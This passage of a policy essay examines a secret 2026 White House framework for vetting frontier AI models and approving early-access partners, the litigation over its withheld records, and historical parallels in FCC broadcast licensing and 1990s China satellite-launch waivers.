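A bank, power company or hospital that gets a Mythos-class model a few weeks early can find and repair flaws in its own software before criminals have the same tool. Others can benefit too, because if one bank finds a flaw in a database that a hundred banks use, and the supplier fixes it, all of them are safer. This is a good public reason to let such organisations go first. Anthropic described the June recipients of Mythos 5 as "cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", according to the Associated Press.

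A security firm, by contrast, sells what the model finds. Suppose a firm has 100 engineers who each bill $2,000 a day, and the model doubles their output. OpenAI's first customers had GPT-5.6 for 13 days, or about eight working days, before the public did. If the firm could sell all the extra work, that head start would be worth $1.6 million, and a head start of six months, or about 125 working days, would be worth $25 million. The executive order sets no limit on early access, so the value of a head start depends on officials and the laboratory.

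A company that builds products on these models risks losing business if a competitor gets access and it does not. A maker of legal software with early access can show law firms features that its rivals cannot match. The law firms may not know why, because customers cannot find out whether their suppliers have privileged access, as Protect Democracy notes. Companies that train their own models would also like early access to competing models, though a laboratory is unlikely to nominate a direct competitor.

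RUSI judged that being named a trusted partner probably has commercial value in itself, and that a close relationship with the government can help laboratories win contracts. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as perhaps one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. These are impressions, and nobody has published an estimate of what any company has earned from being on the list. The head starts known so far have been short, but a company deciding whether to flatter an official will also consider its access to future models.

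### The August framework

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the administration had finished the voluntary framework by its deadline. The document is seven pages long and dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny. The official would not describe its contents, and said that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already read a draft and sent in edits in late July, according to *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026). On 4 August the White House went through the finished text with company staff. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those who would know the details. The White House official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than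 the three laboratories. But a source told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, that only a handful had attended the meeting, and companies without an invitation learned nothing.

Judging by the guest list, invitations seem to have depended on size rather than loyalty. Anthropic received a draft and was invited, although it was in court with the Pentagon and had been the administration's main target in June. The companies left out were generally small or worked on open-source models. The evidence so far therefore suggests regulatory capture, or plain convenience, more than patronage. The same may not be true of the list of partners, and outsiders cannot make the same comparison for it.

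The framework's text is known only through people who attended the meetings. They told Axios that it covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. The last two conditions are not clearly defined. Companies should submit a model when it is close to release. During the review, which lasts up to 30 days, they must store the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who uses it and limit their own employees' access. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, so no single office is responsible for the result.

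Vague conditions give officials discretion over whether a model counts as covered and, if it does, a say in who may use it early.

The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and according to Axios it states that nothing in it should restrict such models after release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, reported the same exemption from three people familiar with the policy, and described officials as trying to limit security risks without losing the technology race to China. A practical argument for the exemption is that approving partners one by one can't control a model that has already been widely downloaded. Officials could still test an open model before its release, when a test would matter most. The exemption covers models close to the frontier, since Kimi K3, which the Chinese company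 Moonshot AI released in July, largely matched Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

Small developers disagree about whether the exemption helps them. It spares them the delay and paperwork, but some told Nolan that customers may come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". These developers also said they do not know whether they could voluntarily submit an open model for the same approval.

The exemption suits Nvidia, which sells chips used to run open models and whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, is a prominent advocate of them. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Huang met Trump and Lutnick in the week before the August briefing and that Nvidia staff attended the briefing. These meetings are evidence of access and timing, but not that Nvidia influenced the exemption. The same rule helps dozens of companies that were not invited, and the fear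 of slowing American open models while Chinese ones spread is widespread enough to explain the exemption.

The order does not explain why the framework is secret. It classifies the hacking test and the threshold that the test sets, but it neither classifies the framework nor requires anyone to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the framework was supposed to cover confidentiality, intellectual property, the risk of insiders stealing a model and the choice of trusted partners, among other matters. Most of these are ordinary terms in a contract between a government and a supplier. Nolan quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal AI rules, as objecting that a rulebook "doesn't work" if only tech companies know what is in it.

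### The lawsuit and the 30 records

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against what it sees as authoritarian uses of government power, asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework's text, the names of the participants and the legal authority for it. It said it was not asking for the classified test or thresholds. The cyber director's office answered that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, and Protect Democracy sued on 1 September.

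It also asked the court to move quickly. New models appear every few weeks, so by the time an ordinary records case ended, officials would have applied the secret rules to several of them. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) proposed that the agencies finish their searches by 15 September and hand over the records, or justify withholding them, by the end of the month. The founder of Legion LegalTech, the software company that had sued over the Fable ban, was among those who gave supporting statements (*Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026)).

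The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On 30 October the government withheld everything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials had declined to produce the key documents despite the agreement. Protect Democracy received a letter and a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld document and gives a legal ground for withholding it. The index lists 30 records totaling 60 pages.

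| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft of the executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages naming cleared partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects classified national security information. Exemption 3 protects information that another law keeps confidential, and here the government relies on the 2015 act that supports GOLD EAGLE. Exemption 4 protects confidential business information, and Exemption 5 protects internal advice, including advice to the president and legal advice.

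The reasons for withholding the partners' names are fairly strong. Few companies want their customer lists published, and a hacker who knew which water company had an unreleased model could break into that company to use it.

The case for withholding the framework is weaker. Exemption 1 applies only to information that officials have properly classified, and in August a White House official referred to the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, which the rules allow under certain conditions, but by then they had shown it to staff from several companies. The protection for internal advice normally covers what officials say before they decide, and the framework was the finished decision. The 2015 act was written for companies that share information about threats, and it's hard to see how it covers rules that the government wrote itself. The government also said it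 could not release any part of the seven pages, not even a paragraph on how a company should apply.

The index lists the draft order because the government offered it as the record covering the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. It includes a discussion between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. If the government has a later legal opinion on the framework, either its search did not find it or the lawyers did not think the request covered it.

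No court had ruled on the exemptions by 6 November, when Bot Mutiny published its account. Judges can review these exemptions more closely than export control decisions. The agency must justify each exemption, and the judge may read the documents in private and decide afresh, although courts usually defer to officials on whether disclosure would harm national security.

### Two letters

On 3 August, the day the official announced that the framework was complete, five Democratic senators wrote to Lutnick and five other senior officials. In the letter, which the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published, the senators accept that the administration may have been responding to real dangers in June. They ask for answers to nine questions within 30 days.

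In their fifth question, the senators asked whether a company facing an adverse decision would get notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, a deadline for the decision and a way to seek reconsideration or appeal. Anthropic got very little of this in June, when, according to Protect Democracy, Commerce gave it ninety minutes to comply. A right of reply would force officials to give reasons, which makes favouritism harder. It would do less for a bank that officials struck off a laboratory's list, because the bank might never learn that anyone had nominated it.

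In their seventh question, the senators asked what legal authority officials had for telling a company, "formally or informally", to change its model while hinting at export controls if it did not. Rent extraction would work in exactly this way, although the senators did not claim that it had happened.

A second letter went to the White House in September from more than 25 organisations on the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The groups asked the White House to publish the framework, Stan reported, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories while everyone else works without knowing what the framework contains. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan's newsletter that the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy. Because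 the critics come from both left and right, their complaints are hard to dismiss as partisan dislike of the president.

### How favouritism could enter

J. Benton Heath made the broadest argument in Just Security on 8 June, four days before the Fable ban. Heath builds on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who showed how a state that controls a crucial point in a network, such as the system for dollar payments, can cut others off from it. Heath calls the second Trump administration a "Chokepoint State", which organises itself around such points to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules. Heath compares a voluntary AI scheme to the administration's offer to universities of privileged access to federal money in return for new obligations. The government would offer companies a place among the trusted partners, and they would give something up to get it.

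Heath argues that powerful companies would go along with this because they have borrowed and spent billions, want protection from competitors, and may prefer an official's discretion to a public rule if they expect to influence the official. Events have supported only part of this theory. Officials did take control of access, and they consulted the leading companies first. But they took control by banning a product rather than by invitation, and the companies have not acted as if they welcome official discretion. OpenAI objected to the process in public. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, whose members include leading AI companies, spoke of a "real need for a formal process", PYMNTS reported. The exemption for open models also helps the leading companies' cheapest competitors.

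The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that because there are no public rules, the administration could treat the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner and exclude the Democratic National Committee without the public ever knowing. A party committee could use a new model to protect its emails or to sort voters before an election. Under the procedure that the index suggests, a laboratory would first have to list both committees as customers, and officials would then strike one out, so the laboratory and anyone who read the email would know. Thirteen days of extra access would probably not change the result of many elections, but a few months might help a party.

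The think tank also fears that the president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor in which he or his family has invested go ahead, or that officials could secretly make a model's release depend on what it says about politics. A laboratory might keep quiet about such a demand because it would rather get its model released than argue, which makes a secret condition harder to detect than a strange name on a partner list.

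Foreign governments may face the same problem. Conner, who also wrote the think tank's article, asked in *Lawfare* in October whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments. A few weeks earlier, Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) carried a report that the White House wanted American systems secured before partners abroad received the models. That is a reasonable priority for an American official, but it could also be an excuse to make an ally wait during a trade dispute.

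Nobody has documented a case in which officials cleared or refused a partner because of its politics. The suspicion that they have rests on their opportunity to do so and on the administration's conduct elsewhere. Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that an administration that has played companies off against one another and retaliated against an AI company should not have the public's blind trust. That is a good reason to demand the records, but it is not evidence about any particular partner on the list.

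The lack of public reports of favoritism is better evidence against flagrant choices than against quiet refusals. Details of the framework leaked within a day of the August meeting, so a flagrant choice, such as approving a donor's company that had done no security work, would probably have leaked from a laboratory too. A quiet refusal would be much easier to hide, since the refused company may not know that it was ever considered. To find one, an investigator would need to compare the customer lists that laboratories submitted with the emails sent in reply, and ask why each missing name was left out. Protect Democracy's narrowed request covers documents that identify the trusted partners, so even if the group wins, it may learn only who was approved.

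## American broadcast licences, from 1927 to today

Since 1927, running a radio or television station in the United States has required a federal licence. For most of that time the government gave the licences away, though some were worth millions of dollars. Congress, the courts and historians have studied the results in detail, so favouritism in broadcast licensing is much better understood than the AI decisions of 2026.

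In 1926 a court ruled that the Commerce Secretary, Herbert Hoover, had no power to make radio stations keep to an assigned frequency or set hours. About 200 new stations went on air within months, and many interfered with one another's signals. To deal with this, Congress passed the Radio Act of 1927, which created a commission to license stations if doing so would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". In 1934 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took over licensing and kept the same standard.

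Congress had borrowed the wording from the regulation of railways and utilities, where an official might have to decide whether a town needs a second bus line. It is little help in deciding which of two people should own a radio station. The law forbids the commission to censor programmes, but regulators may consider a station's past conduct when its licence comes up for renewal. In 1930 they refused to renew the licence of John Brinkley, a Kansas doctor who prescribed remedies on air to listeners he had never met. A year later they did the same to Robert Shuler, a Los Angeles preacher who abused Catholics and Jews and also accused city officials of corruption. Courts upheld both decisions, reasoning that judging past broadcasts was not censorship. Shuler's case is more troubling than Brinkley's, because the broadcasts held against him included attacks on people in power.

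### How the commission chose among rivals

The hardest choices came when several applicants wanted the same channel. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission could not grant one of two conflicting applications without hearing the other, so rivals went through a joint trial called a comparative hearing. Their lawyers called and cross-examined witnesses before a hearing examiner, an official who acted much like a judge and recommended a winner. The seven commissioners, all appointed by the president, could accept or overrule the recommendation.

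The commission compared applicants' local roots, broadcasting experience, planned programmes and other media holdings, and considered whether the owners would run the station themselves. No rule set how much each factor counted. These decisions became more important in 1952, when the commission ended a four-year freeze on new television stations and many applicants sought the channels.

### The Johnson family's stations

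In early 1943, while Lyndon Johnson was a Texas congressman, his wife Lady Bird paid $17,500 for KTBC, a small Austin radio station that could broadcast only in daylight. Within months of approving the sale, the commission let KTBC move to a better frequency, stay on air at night and quadruple its power. In 1952 Lady Bird Johnson's company received the only Austin television channel that most sets of the time could pick up. Nobody else had applied for it. The city had no second television station until 1965, so KTBC could choose programmes from all three national networks, and the family grew rich.

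Robert Caro set out the grounds for suspicion in *Means of Ascent* (1990). Johnson had helped protect the commission from a hostile congressional investigation around the time of the purchase, and an earlier group of buyers had failed to get the station. Johnson always said the business was his wife's. Louis Kohlmeier of the *Wall Street Journal*, who won a Pulitzer Prize for reporting on the family's fortune, found no record in the commission's public files of Johnson intervening.

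There is proof of the decisions and their value, but not of any request for favours. The commission may still have favoured the couple, since an official who wants to please a congressman can do so without being asked. It is equally unclear why nobody else applied in 1952. Others may have seen no profit in Austin, or they may have assumed that a senator's wife would win.

### The Miami Channel 10 affair

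Four applicants wanted Miami's Channel 10. The examiner recommended WKAT, a radio station owned by Frank Katzentine, but in February 1957 the commissioners chose a subsidiary of National Airlines instead. A year later a House subcommittee learned that Thurman Whiteside, a Miami lawyer, had given money to Richard Mack, a commissioner who had voted for the airline. The trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting (1958) reported the charge that Mack had sold his vote for $2,650. The subcommittee's chief counsel called Whiteside a "fixer" who worked on the airline's behalf.

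Mack said that Whiteside was a lifelong friend, that the money had nothing to do with the vote, and that he had never pledged his vote to anyone. Whiteside described the payments as loans, but according to Broadcasting Telecasting, his explanations of how he had recorded them thoroughly confused the subcommittee. Katzentine testified that Mack had admitted being "over a barrel" and had offered to go to Miami to get released from a pledge.

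Katzentine was not a neutral witness. He had lost the channel, and he had twice travelled to Washington to see Mack in private, once with the chairman of the Florida utilities commission, on which Mack had served. He insisted that he had asked Mack only to "do what was right".

Mack resigned in March 1958, and a grand jury indicted him and Whiteside. The first trial ended in a hung jury. A second jury acquitted Whiteside, and Mack, who was ill, was never retried. The payments and private visits are established, but no court found that Mack sold his vote. The subcommittee's report criticised commissioners more widely for taking loans, gifts and travel from the industry.

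The commission disqualified the airline's company, Katzentine's and a third applicant for their private approaches. That left L. B. Wilson, Inc., which went on air in November 1961 after the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) ruled in *WKAT, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1961). Three new rivals then applied, and the commission did not make its final award to Wilson until July 1964, eleven years after the contest began.

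### Inconsistent awards

Bernard Schwartz, the chief counsel who had called Whiteside a fixer, was a law professor at New York University. He left the subcommittee in February 1958 amid a quarrel over how to run the inquiry, and the next year he published *Comparative Television and the Chancellor's Foot*, a study of the television awards. The title refers to an old complaint that when English judges followed their own consciences, justice varied as much as the length of their feet.

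Schwartz compared the commission's decisions and found that the weight of each factor shifted from case to case. In 1954, for example, the commission turned down the McClatchy company for a Sacramento channel largely because the company already owned newspapers and radio stations, but it gave a Tampa channel to the owner of the *Tampa Tribune*. In 1957, before Schwartz published, the D.C. Circuit sent back another Miami case, *Sunbeam Television Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*, because the commission appeared not to have applied consistent standards.

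McClatchy's papers usually backed Democrats, and Republicans controlled the commission by 1954, so critics suspected a political motive. Two cases are too few to confirm or rule that out. Inconsistent awards show that the stated factors did not decide the outcome, but they do not show whether party, friendship, a better lawyer or carelessness did. To test for party bias, a researcher would have to list every contested award with each applicant's politics and the examiner's recommendation. If the commissioners overruled examiners in favour of Republicans much more often than in favour of Democrats, that would be evidence of bias but not proof, because Republican applicants might have differed in some other way, such as having more money to prepare a better application.

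### Nixon and the *Washington Post*

The best evidence of a political motive is a White House tape from 15 September 1972, when the *Washington Post* was reporting on the Watergate burglary. Richard Nixon said on the tape that the paper would have "damnable, damnable problems" because its owners had a television station and would have to get the licence renewed.

The company owned two stations in Florida, including Miami's Channel 10, which it had bought from L. B. Wilson. Both licences were due for renewal early in 1973, and around the new year rival groups filed challenges to both. The challengers included George Champion Jr., who had raised money for Nixon's campaign in Florida.

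Katharine Graham, the company's head, wrote in *Personal History* (1997) that the defence cost more than a million dollars in legal fees. The company's shares fell from $38 to about $17. The whole market fell in 1973, so the challenges can explain only part of the drop. The challengers eventually gave up or lost, and the commission renewed both licences.

The tape proves that the president wanted to use renewals against a critic. No one has produced an order from the White House to file the challenges. Nixon's supporters may have acted on a hint, or they may just have seen a chance to win a profitable station from an owner the president disliked. The commission never refused the company anything, but the licences took more than two years to secure, and the uncertainty harmed the company.

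### Banning private approaches

The most direct reform came out of the same House hearings as the Miami scandal. In 1957 the commission had moved Channel 2 from Springfield, Illinois, to St. Louis, where a company called Signal Hill stood to get it. Signal Hill's president, Harry Tenenbaum, admitted to the subcommittee that he had visited every commissioner's office while the case was pending. He had also taken each commissioner to lunch at least once, and had given each a turkey in both 1955 and 1956.

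Tenenbaum also wrote to each commissioner ten days before the decision and seven weeks after the deadline for comments. He argued that the channel would reach 166,700 more Illinois homes from St. Louis than from Springfield. This countered the Springfield side's main argument, that the move would deprive Illinois of its fair share of service. The Springfield side did not know about the letter, so it could not respond.

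The government's lawyers told the Supreme Court about the testimony, and the case went back to the D.C. Circuit. The commission argued that it had been making a general rule about channels, and that the ban on private approaches applied only to licensing cases. The Justice Department disagreed in open court. It said that the case involved competing private claims to a valuable privilege, whatever the procedure was called, and that fairness required the commission to decide it in the open. In *Sangamon Valley Television Corp. v. United States* (1959), the court agreed with the department and cancelled the commission's decision.

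The commission held a hearing on the private contacts, and in 1961 proposed to fix its old decision by letting everyone comment on what Tenenbaum had said. In *Sangamon Valley Television Corporation v. United States of America* (1961), the court ordered a new proceeding instead. It accepted the commission's finding that no commissioner or company was disqualified, since such visits had been fairly common, but warned that the same conduct in future would be a ground for disqualification. The Springfield side had also lobbied, with one applicant sending the chairman a telegram and the mayor talking to several commissioners.

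*Sangamon Valley* helped later applicants more than it helped the losing side. Signal Hill's station was already on Channel 2, the court let it stay there for the time being, and St. Louis has kept the channel ever since. The judges learned of the lunches, the turkeys and the letter only because Congress had put witnesses under oath.

### Selling the frequencies

Ronald Coase, an economist then at the University of Virginia, thought the commission should not be choosing broadcasters at all. His *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959) rejected the usual justification that frequencies are scarce, so someone in government must decide who gets them. Coase answered that land, steel and newsprint are scarce too, and people buy them. He blamed the chaos of 1926 on the lack of enforceable rights, much as farmers would quarrel over fields without boundaries. If the government defined the right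 to use a frequency and sold it to the highest bidder, the owner could use or resell it, and courts could treat interference like trespass. Coase also pointed out that Americans would never accept a federal commission that picked newspaper owners.

Coase also had an explanation for the scandals. When officials award rights worth millions to one business and deny them to others, he wrote, "it is no wonder if some applicants become overanxious". Each applicant tries to use influence because none can be sure what the others are doing. Katzentine's trips to Washington fit this explanation well. When Coase presented the idea to the commission that December, one commissioner asked whether it was all a big joke.

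Opponents of auctions said that frequencies belong to the public and should not go to whoever has the most money. This is a fair worry about who gets to speak, but it also applied to the old system, under which owners could sell their stations at the market price and the first licensee kept the gain.

The comparative hearing lasted another 34 years, and its worst faults by then were almost the reverse of those in Schwartz's study. A 1965 policy statement had tried to make awards more predictable. It put great weight on "integration", which meant that a station's owners would also manage it. The commission later turned this into a score for each owner who promised to work at the station:

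*score* = 10,000 × *s* × (*h* / 40)²

Here *s* is the owner's share of the company and *h* is the number of hours a week the owner promised to work. An applicant's total was the sum of its owners' scores. A lead of 1,250 points counted as "clear", and nothing else about the owners could outweigh a clear lead. A sole owner promising 40 hours scored 10,000 and clearly beat one promising 36 hours, who scored 8,100, even if the loser was a veteran broadcaster who had always lived in the town and the winner knew nothing about broadcasting or the place. An owner promising 37 hours (8,556 points) would also have lost clearly, but one promising 38 hours (9,025 points) would not.

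The Federal Communications Commission favoured applicants who promised to run their stations personally. Susan Bechtel, who applied for an FM station in Selbyville, Delaware, was the only one of four applicants who did not make that promise, though her station would have reached 21% more people than the winner's. The commission told her that a complaint about the preference belonged in a general rulemaking, and gave the permit to someone else. In *Susan M. Bechtel v. Federal Communications Commission* (1993), the D.C. Circuit struck down the preference as arbitrary. In 28 years the commission had gathered no evidence that stations run by their owners served anyone better, and it could not name one winner who had kept the promise for an appreciable time. Winners could sell after a year to a buyer who did not plan to run the station personally.

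The formula was objective, which was part of the commission's defence of it. A published score makes it hard for an official to help a friend, but an applicant can still win with a promise that is easy to make and means little. The court could see this because the commission had to give its reasons and losing applicants could appeal.

Congress had already looked for other ways to award licences. In the 1980s the commission used lotteries to assign many mobile-phone licences, which removed favouritism but attracted speculators, who filed hundreds of thousands of applications. A group of dentists won the licence for Cape Cod in 1989 and soon sold it for about $41 million. Congress authorised auctions for mobile licences in 1993, and in 1997 it extended them to contested licences for new commercial broadcast stations. Coase's proposal to sell licences, once treated as a joke, had become law.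 It is unclear whether a sale could settle who may release an AI model.

### Where discretion survived

Auctions decide who gets a new channel, but most stations already have an owner. A television licence usually lasts eight years, and the commission must then decide whether to renew it. In 1996 Congress made renewal much easier for owners by ending contests between existing licensees and would-be replacements, so the kind of challenge that hurt the *Post* is no longer possible. Outsiders can still ask the commission to refuse a renewal. Under the law, the commission "shall grant" one if the station has served the public interest and has committed no serious violation of the rules and no pattern of lesser ones. Refusals have been very rare, but the public interest condition still uses the wording from 1927.

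Mergers are the second opening. A company that buys stations needs the commission's approval to transfer their licences, and the commission again applies the public interest test. It aims to decide on large mergers within 180 days but faces no penalty for taking longer. The companies may lose financing and staff during a long review.

In 2024 Paramount, which owns the CBS network, agreed to an $8 billion merger with Skydance, a film company. The deal needed the FCC's approval because CBS owned 28 stations. That October Trump, then a candidate, sued CBS over its editing of an interview with his opponent, Kamala Harris. The FCC's chairman dismissed a complaint about the same interview, but after Trump took office the new chairman, Brendan Carr, revived it.

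Paramount settled Trump's lawsuit in early July 2025 for $16 million, most of it for a future presidential library, and did not apologise. Skydance then promised to end diversity programmes and to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias at CBS News. The commission approved the merger on 24 July by two votes to one.

Paramount and Carr both said that the lawsuit and the merger review were unrelated, and no public document shows that anyone made approval depend on the payment. The suspicion that they were linked rests on the timing, on the widespread view among lawyers that Trump's case was weak, and on the size of the payment, which was 0.2% of the value of the merger. Companies do settle weak lawsuits to be rid of them, and Paramount's directors may have wanted to end this one anyway. Skydance, however, made written promises to the commission about CBS News, including how the network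 would police its news for bias. The commission, which is not allowed to censor news, relied on these promises in its approval.

### Kimmel and the ABC licences

In September 2025 ABC late-night host Jimmy Kimmel spoke in a monologue about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, FCC chairman Brendan Carr called the monologue part of a "concerted effort to lie to the American people". He also told a podcast host that unless the companies dealt with Kimmel themselves, there would be "additional work for the FCC ahead". Nexstar and Sinclair, two large owners of ABC affiliates, dropped the show, and ABC suspended it. At the time, Nexstar was seeking approval for a $6.2 billion purchase of a rival.

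Carr said afterwards that he had made no threat and that ABC had made a business decision. Affiliates may have disliked the monologue for their own reasons, but Carr's remark is public, and it linked a named programme to the regulator's workload. Kimmel was back within a week. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called one of Carr's threats to broadcasters "dangerous as hell", and ABC later quoted him in a filing covered by Winslow in *ABC Blasts FCC Early Station Renewal Demand as 'Unconstitutional Retaliation'*.

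The following April another Kimmel joke angered Trump, who publicly called for ABC to fire the host. The next day, 28 April 2026, the commission ordered all eight ABC-owned stations to apply for renewal within 30 days, although none was due until 2028 at the earliest. The commission had not used this power for more than half a century, according to Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026). ABC (2026) said in its August complaint that such applications ordinarily take months to prepare. Advanced Television's *Broadcasters worry ABC early licence review sets dangerous precedent* (2026) reported that the head of the National Association of Broadcasters, whose members compete with ABC, called the order "unprecedented" and said it created uncertainty for all of them.

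The FCC's *Defendants' Combined Motion to Dismiss* (2026) sets out the commission's defence. In March 2025, months before the Kirk monologue, Carr had opened an investigation into reports that Disney, ABC's owner, had used race or sex in decisions on hiring, pay and promotion. Staff sent Disney questions that June and more in February 2026, and found its answers of 21 April inadequate. An existing rule lets the commission call for an early renewal application when it considers one "essential to the proper conduct of a hearing or investigation". The commission added that the stations could keep broadcasting throughout the review, and that even if it refused to renew their licences, the licences would stay in force through any appeal.

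The commission also argued in the filing that ABC had to show that the review would not have been ordered "but for" hostility to ABC's speech. The commission attributed the review to Disney's lack of cooperation. Carr made a broader case on television in July, saying that broadcasters use airwaves worth billions of dollars for free and must "operate in the public interest" in return (Noveck, 2026, *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC*).

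Parts of this defence are sound. Employment discrimination has long been a ground for refusing a licence, the investigation was more than a year old, and a commission that licenses stations can reach their parent company only through the stations. The timing is harder to explain. The order came a week after Disney's answers but one day after the president's demand. On 15 May, 17 days after the order, staff sent Disney an eleven-page document detailing what was wrong with the answers.

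Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the three-member FCC, said in a statement on the commission's website that no amount of capitulation would buy media companies protection. A company that pays to be left alone cannot enforce the bargain. ABC, for example, settled a defamation suit by Trump in December 2024 with $15 million for his presidential library, and 16 months later its licences were under review.

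On 25 November 2026 a federal judge, Loren AliKhan, blocked the early review of ABC's licences. She found that ABC was likely to prove retaliation and wrote that "this is not a close case", according to *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC* (Associated Press, 2026). She concluded that the threat of losing a licence was enough to chill "a broadcaster of ordinary firmness", even if the commission never carried it out. She also wrote that Carr had taken Trump's rhetoric "as his marching orders" (Butts, 2026, *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss*).

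The ruling is preliminary, but it means that a judge who has read both sides' evidence expects ABC to win. AliKhan, whom President Biden appointed, refused ABC's wider request to bar the commission from making any formal or informal threats over ABC's programmes, because the network had not specified what those future threats might be. The commission says that the ruling is wrong on the facts and the law, and Carr has promised to appeal.

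The injunction came 99 days after ABC sued and almost seven months after the order. ABC could wait because its stations stayed on air. The injunction also leaves other pressure in place. The commission has been trying to make ABC's talk show *The View* give rival candidates equal airtime, although it classed the programme as exempt news in 2002. Commander (2026) reports in *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling* that Gomez called the commission "a paper tiger" after the ruling and urged other broadcasters to choose courage. That may be harder for a small station owner without Disney's lawyers.

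Current rules cap the number of stations that one company may own in a local market. In the largest radio markets, those with 45 or more stations, the limit is eight. *FCC Sets December Vote to Update Ownership Rules* (Manfredi, 2026) reports that the commissioners will vote in December on a plan to treat the caps as baselines and decide each case separately. Fixed caps can be too crude for a market that now competes with streaming. But they prevent a company from getting a ninth station whatever it says about the president. Under the plan, the company would have to ask the commission, which could favour companies that support the president.

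## Permission to launch American satellites in China, 1989 to 1999

In the 1990s, an American company that wanted to launch a satellite on a Chinese rocket needed the president to decide that the launch was in the national interest. Rival applicants for a television channel could argue their case at a hearing and appeal if they lost, but the satellite company had no such hearing.

The Reagan administration first allowed American satellites to be launched in China in 1988. After Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, Congress suspended the launches, first in a spending law and then, in February 1990, in section 902 of a foreign relations act. The president could lift the suspension by reporting to Congress that this was "in the national interest", a very broad standard. Companies also needed an ordinary export licence. The State Department issued these for all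 satellites until late 1992, when the Commerce Department took over licensing the less sensitive satellites.

*China* (Kan, 2003), a Congressional Research Service chronology, lists 13 waivers for 20 satellite projects between December 1989 and February 1998. George H. W. Bush issued three and Bill Clinton ten. On 30 April 1991, Bush cleared an Australian and a Swedish project but refused to license American parts for a Chinese satellite. *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Restrictions on U.S. Satellite Component Exports* (Fitzwater, 1991) attributed the refusal to Chinese companies' activities that raised fears about the spread of weapons. Bush allowed the parts to be exported sixteen months later.

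### State or Commerce

In August 1993 the Clinton administration imposed sanctions on Chinese companies for selling missile technology to Pakistan. The State Department held that the sanctions blocked all satellite licences, while the Commerce Department held that they blocked none. The heads of Hughes and Martin Marietta, two large satellite makers, lobbied for exports. In November the national security adviser proposed allowing two satellites under Commerce's control to go ahead and blocking five under State's control. Clinton agreed, so a company's sale could depend on which department licensed its satellite.

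The satellite industry preferred to have the Commerce Department license its exports. In October 1995 Secretary of State Warren Christopher decided that his department would keep control of the more sensitive commercial satellites. Clinton overruled him the following March, and the transfer to Commerce took effect in November 1996. The White House said the controls were as strict as before. Clinton had also given the State and Defense departments the right to review licence applications made to Commerce. The change helped every satellite maker, whatever its politics, so it looks more like regulatory capture than patronage.

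A 1995 decision about Hughes shows why some officials distrusted Commerce. A Chinese rocket exploded that January with a Hughes satellite on board, and the company analysed the failure. A Commerce licensing officer, without consulting State or Defense, let Hughes give the analysis to the Chinese. The Pentagon later concluded that Hughes had shown Chinese engineers serious flaws in how they calculated the stresses on a rocket. The Space Review notes that it was unclear whether Commerce had the authority to approve the transfer.

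### The Loral review

On 15 February 1996 another Chinese rocket, a Long March 3B, exploded after lift-off, destroying a satellite from the American company Loral and hitting a village. China reported six deaths, though the true number was probably higher. Insurers wanted someone outside China to confirm the cause, so a Loral engineer, Wah Lim, chaired a review committee that included Hughes. The committee met Chinese engineers in California in April and in Beijing a week later. It agreed with them that a faulty solder joint had caused the crash.

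Loral had not asked for a licence for this work. In early May the committee's secretary faxed the draft report to China. According to Loral, the secretary deleted the sensitive parts first. Loral's export-control executive then told Lim not to send the report, but it had already been sent. The company reported itself to the government.

The Long March rockets share their boosters with Chinese nuclear missiles, so advice on one can help the other. In May 1997 a classified Pentagon study concluded that Loral and Hughes had harmed national security, but CIA analysts at the time saw no national security concern. The House Select Committee's *Satellite Launches in the PRC* quotes a later team from several agencies, which worried more about Chinese engineers learning how Western firms diagnose faults than about the solder joint. That knowledge could make all of China's rockets and missiles more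 reliable. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation in September 1997.

### The waiver of February 1998

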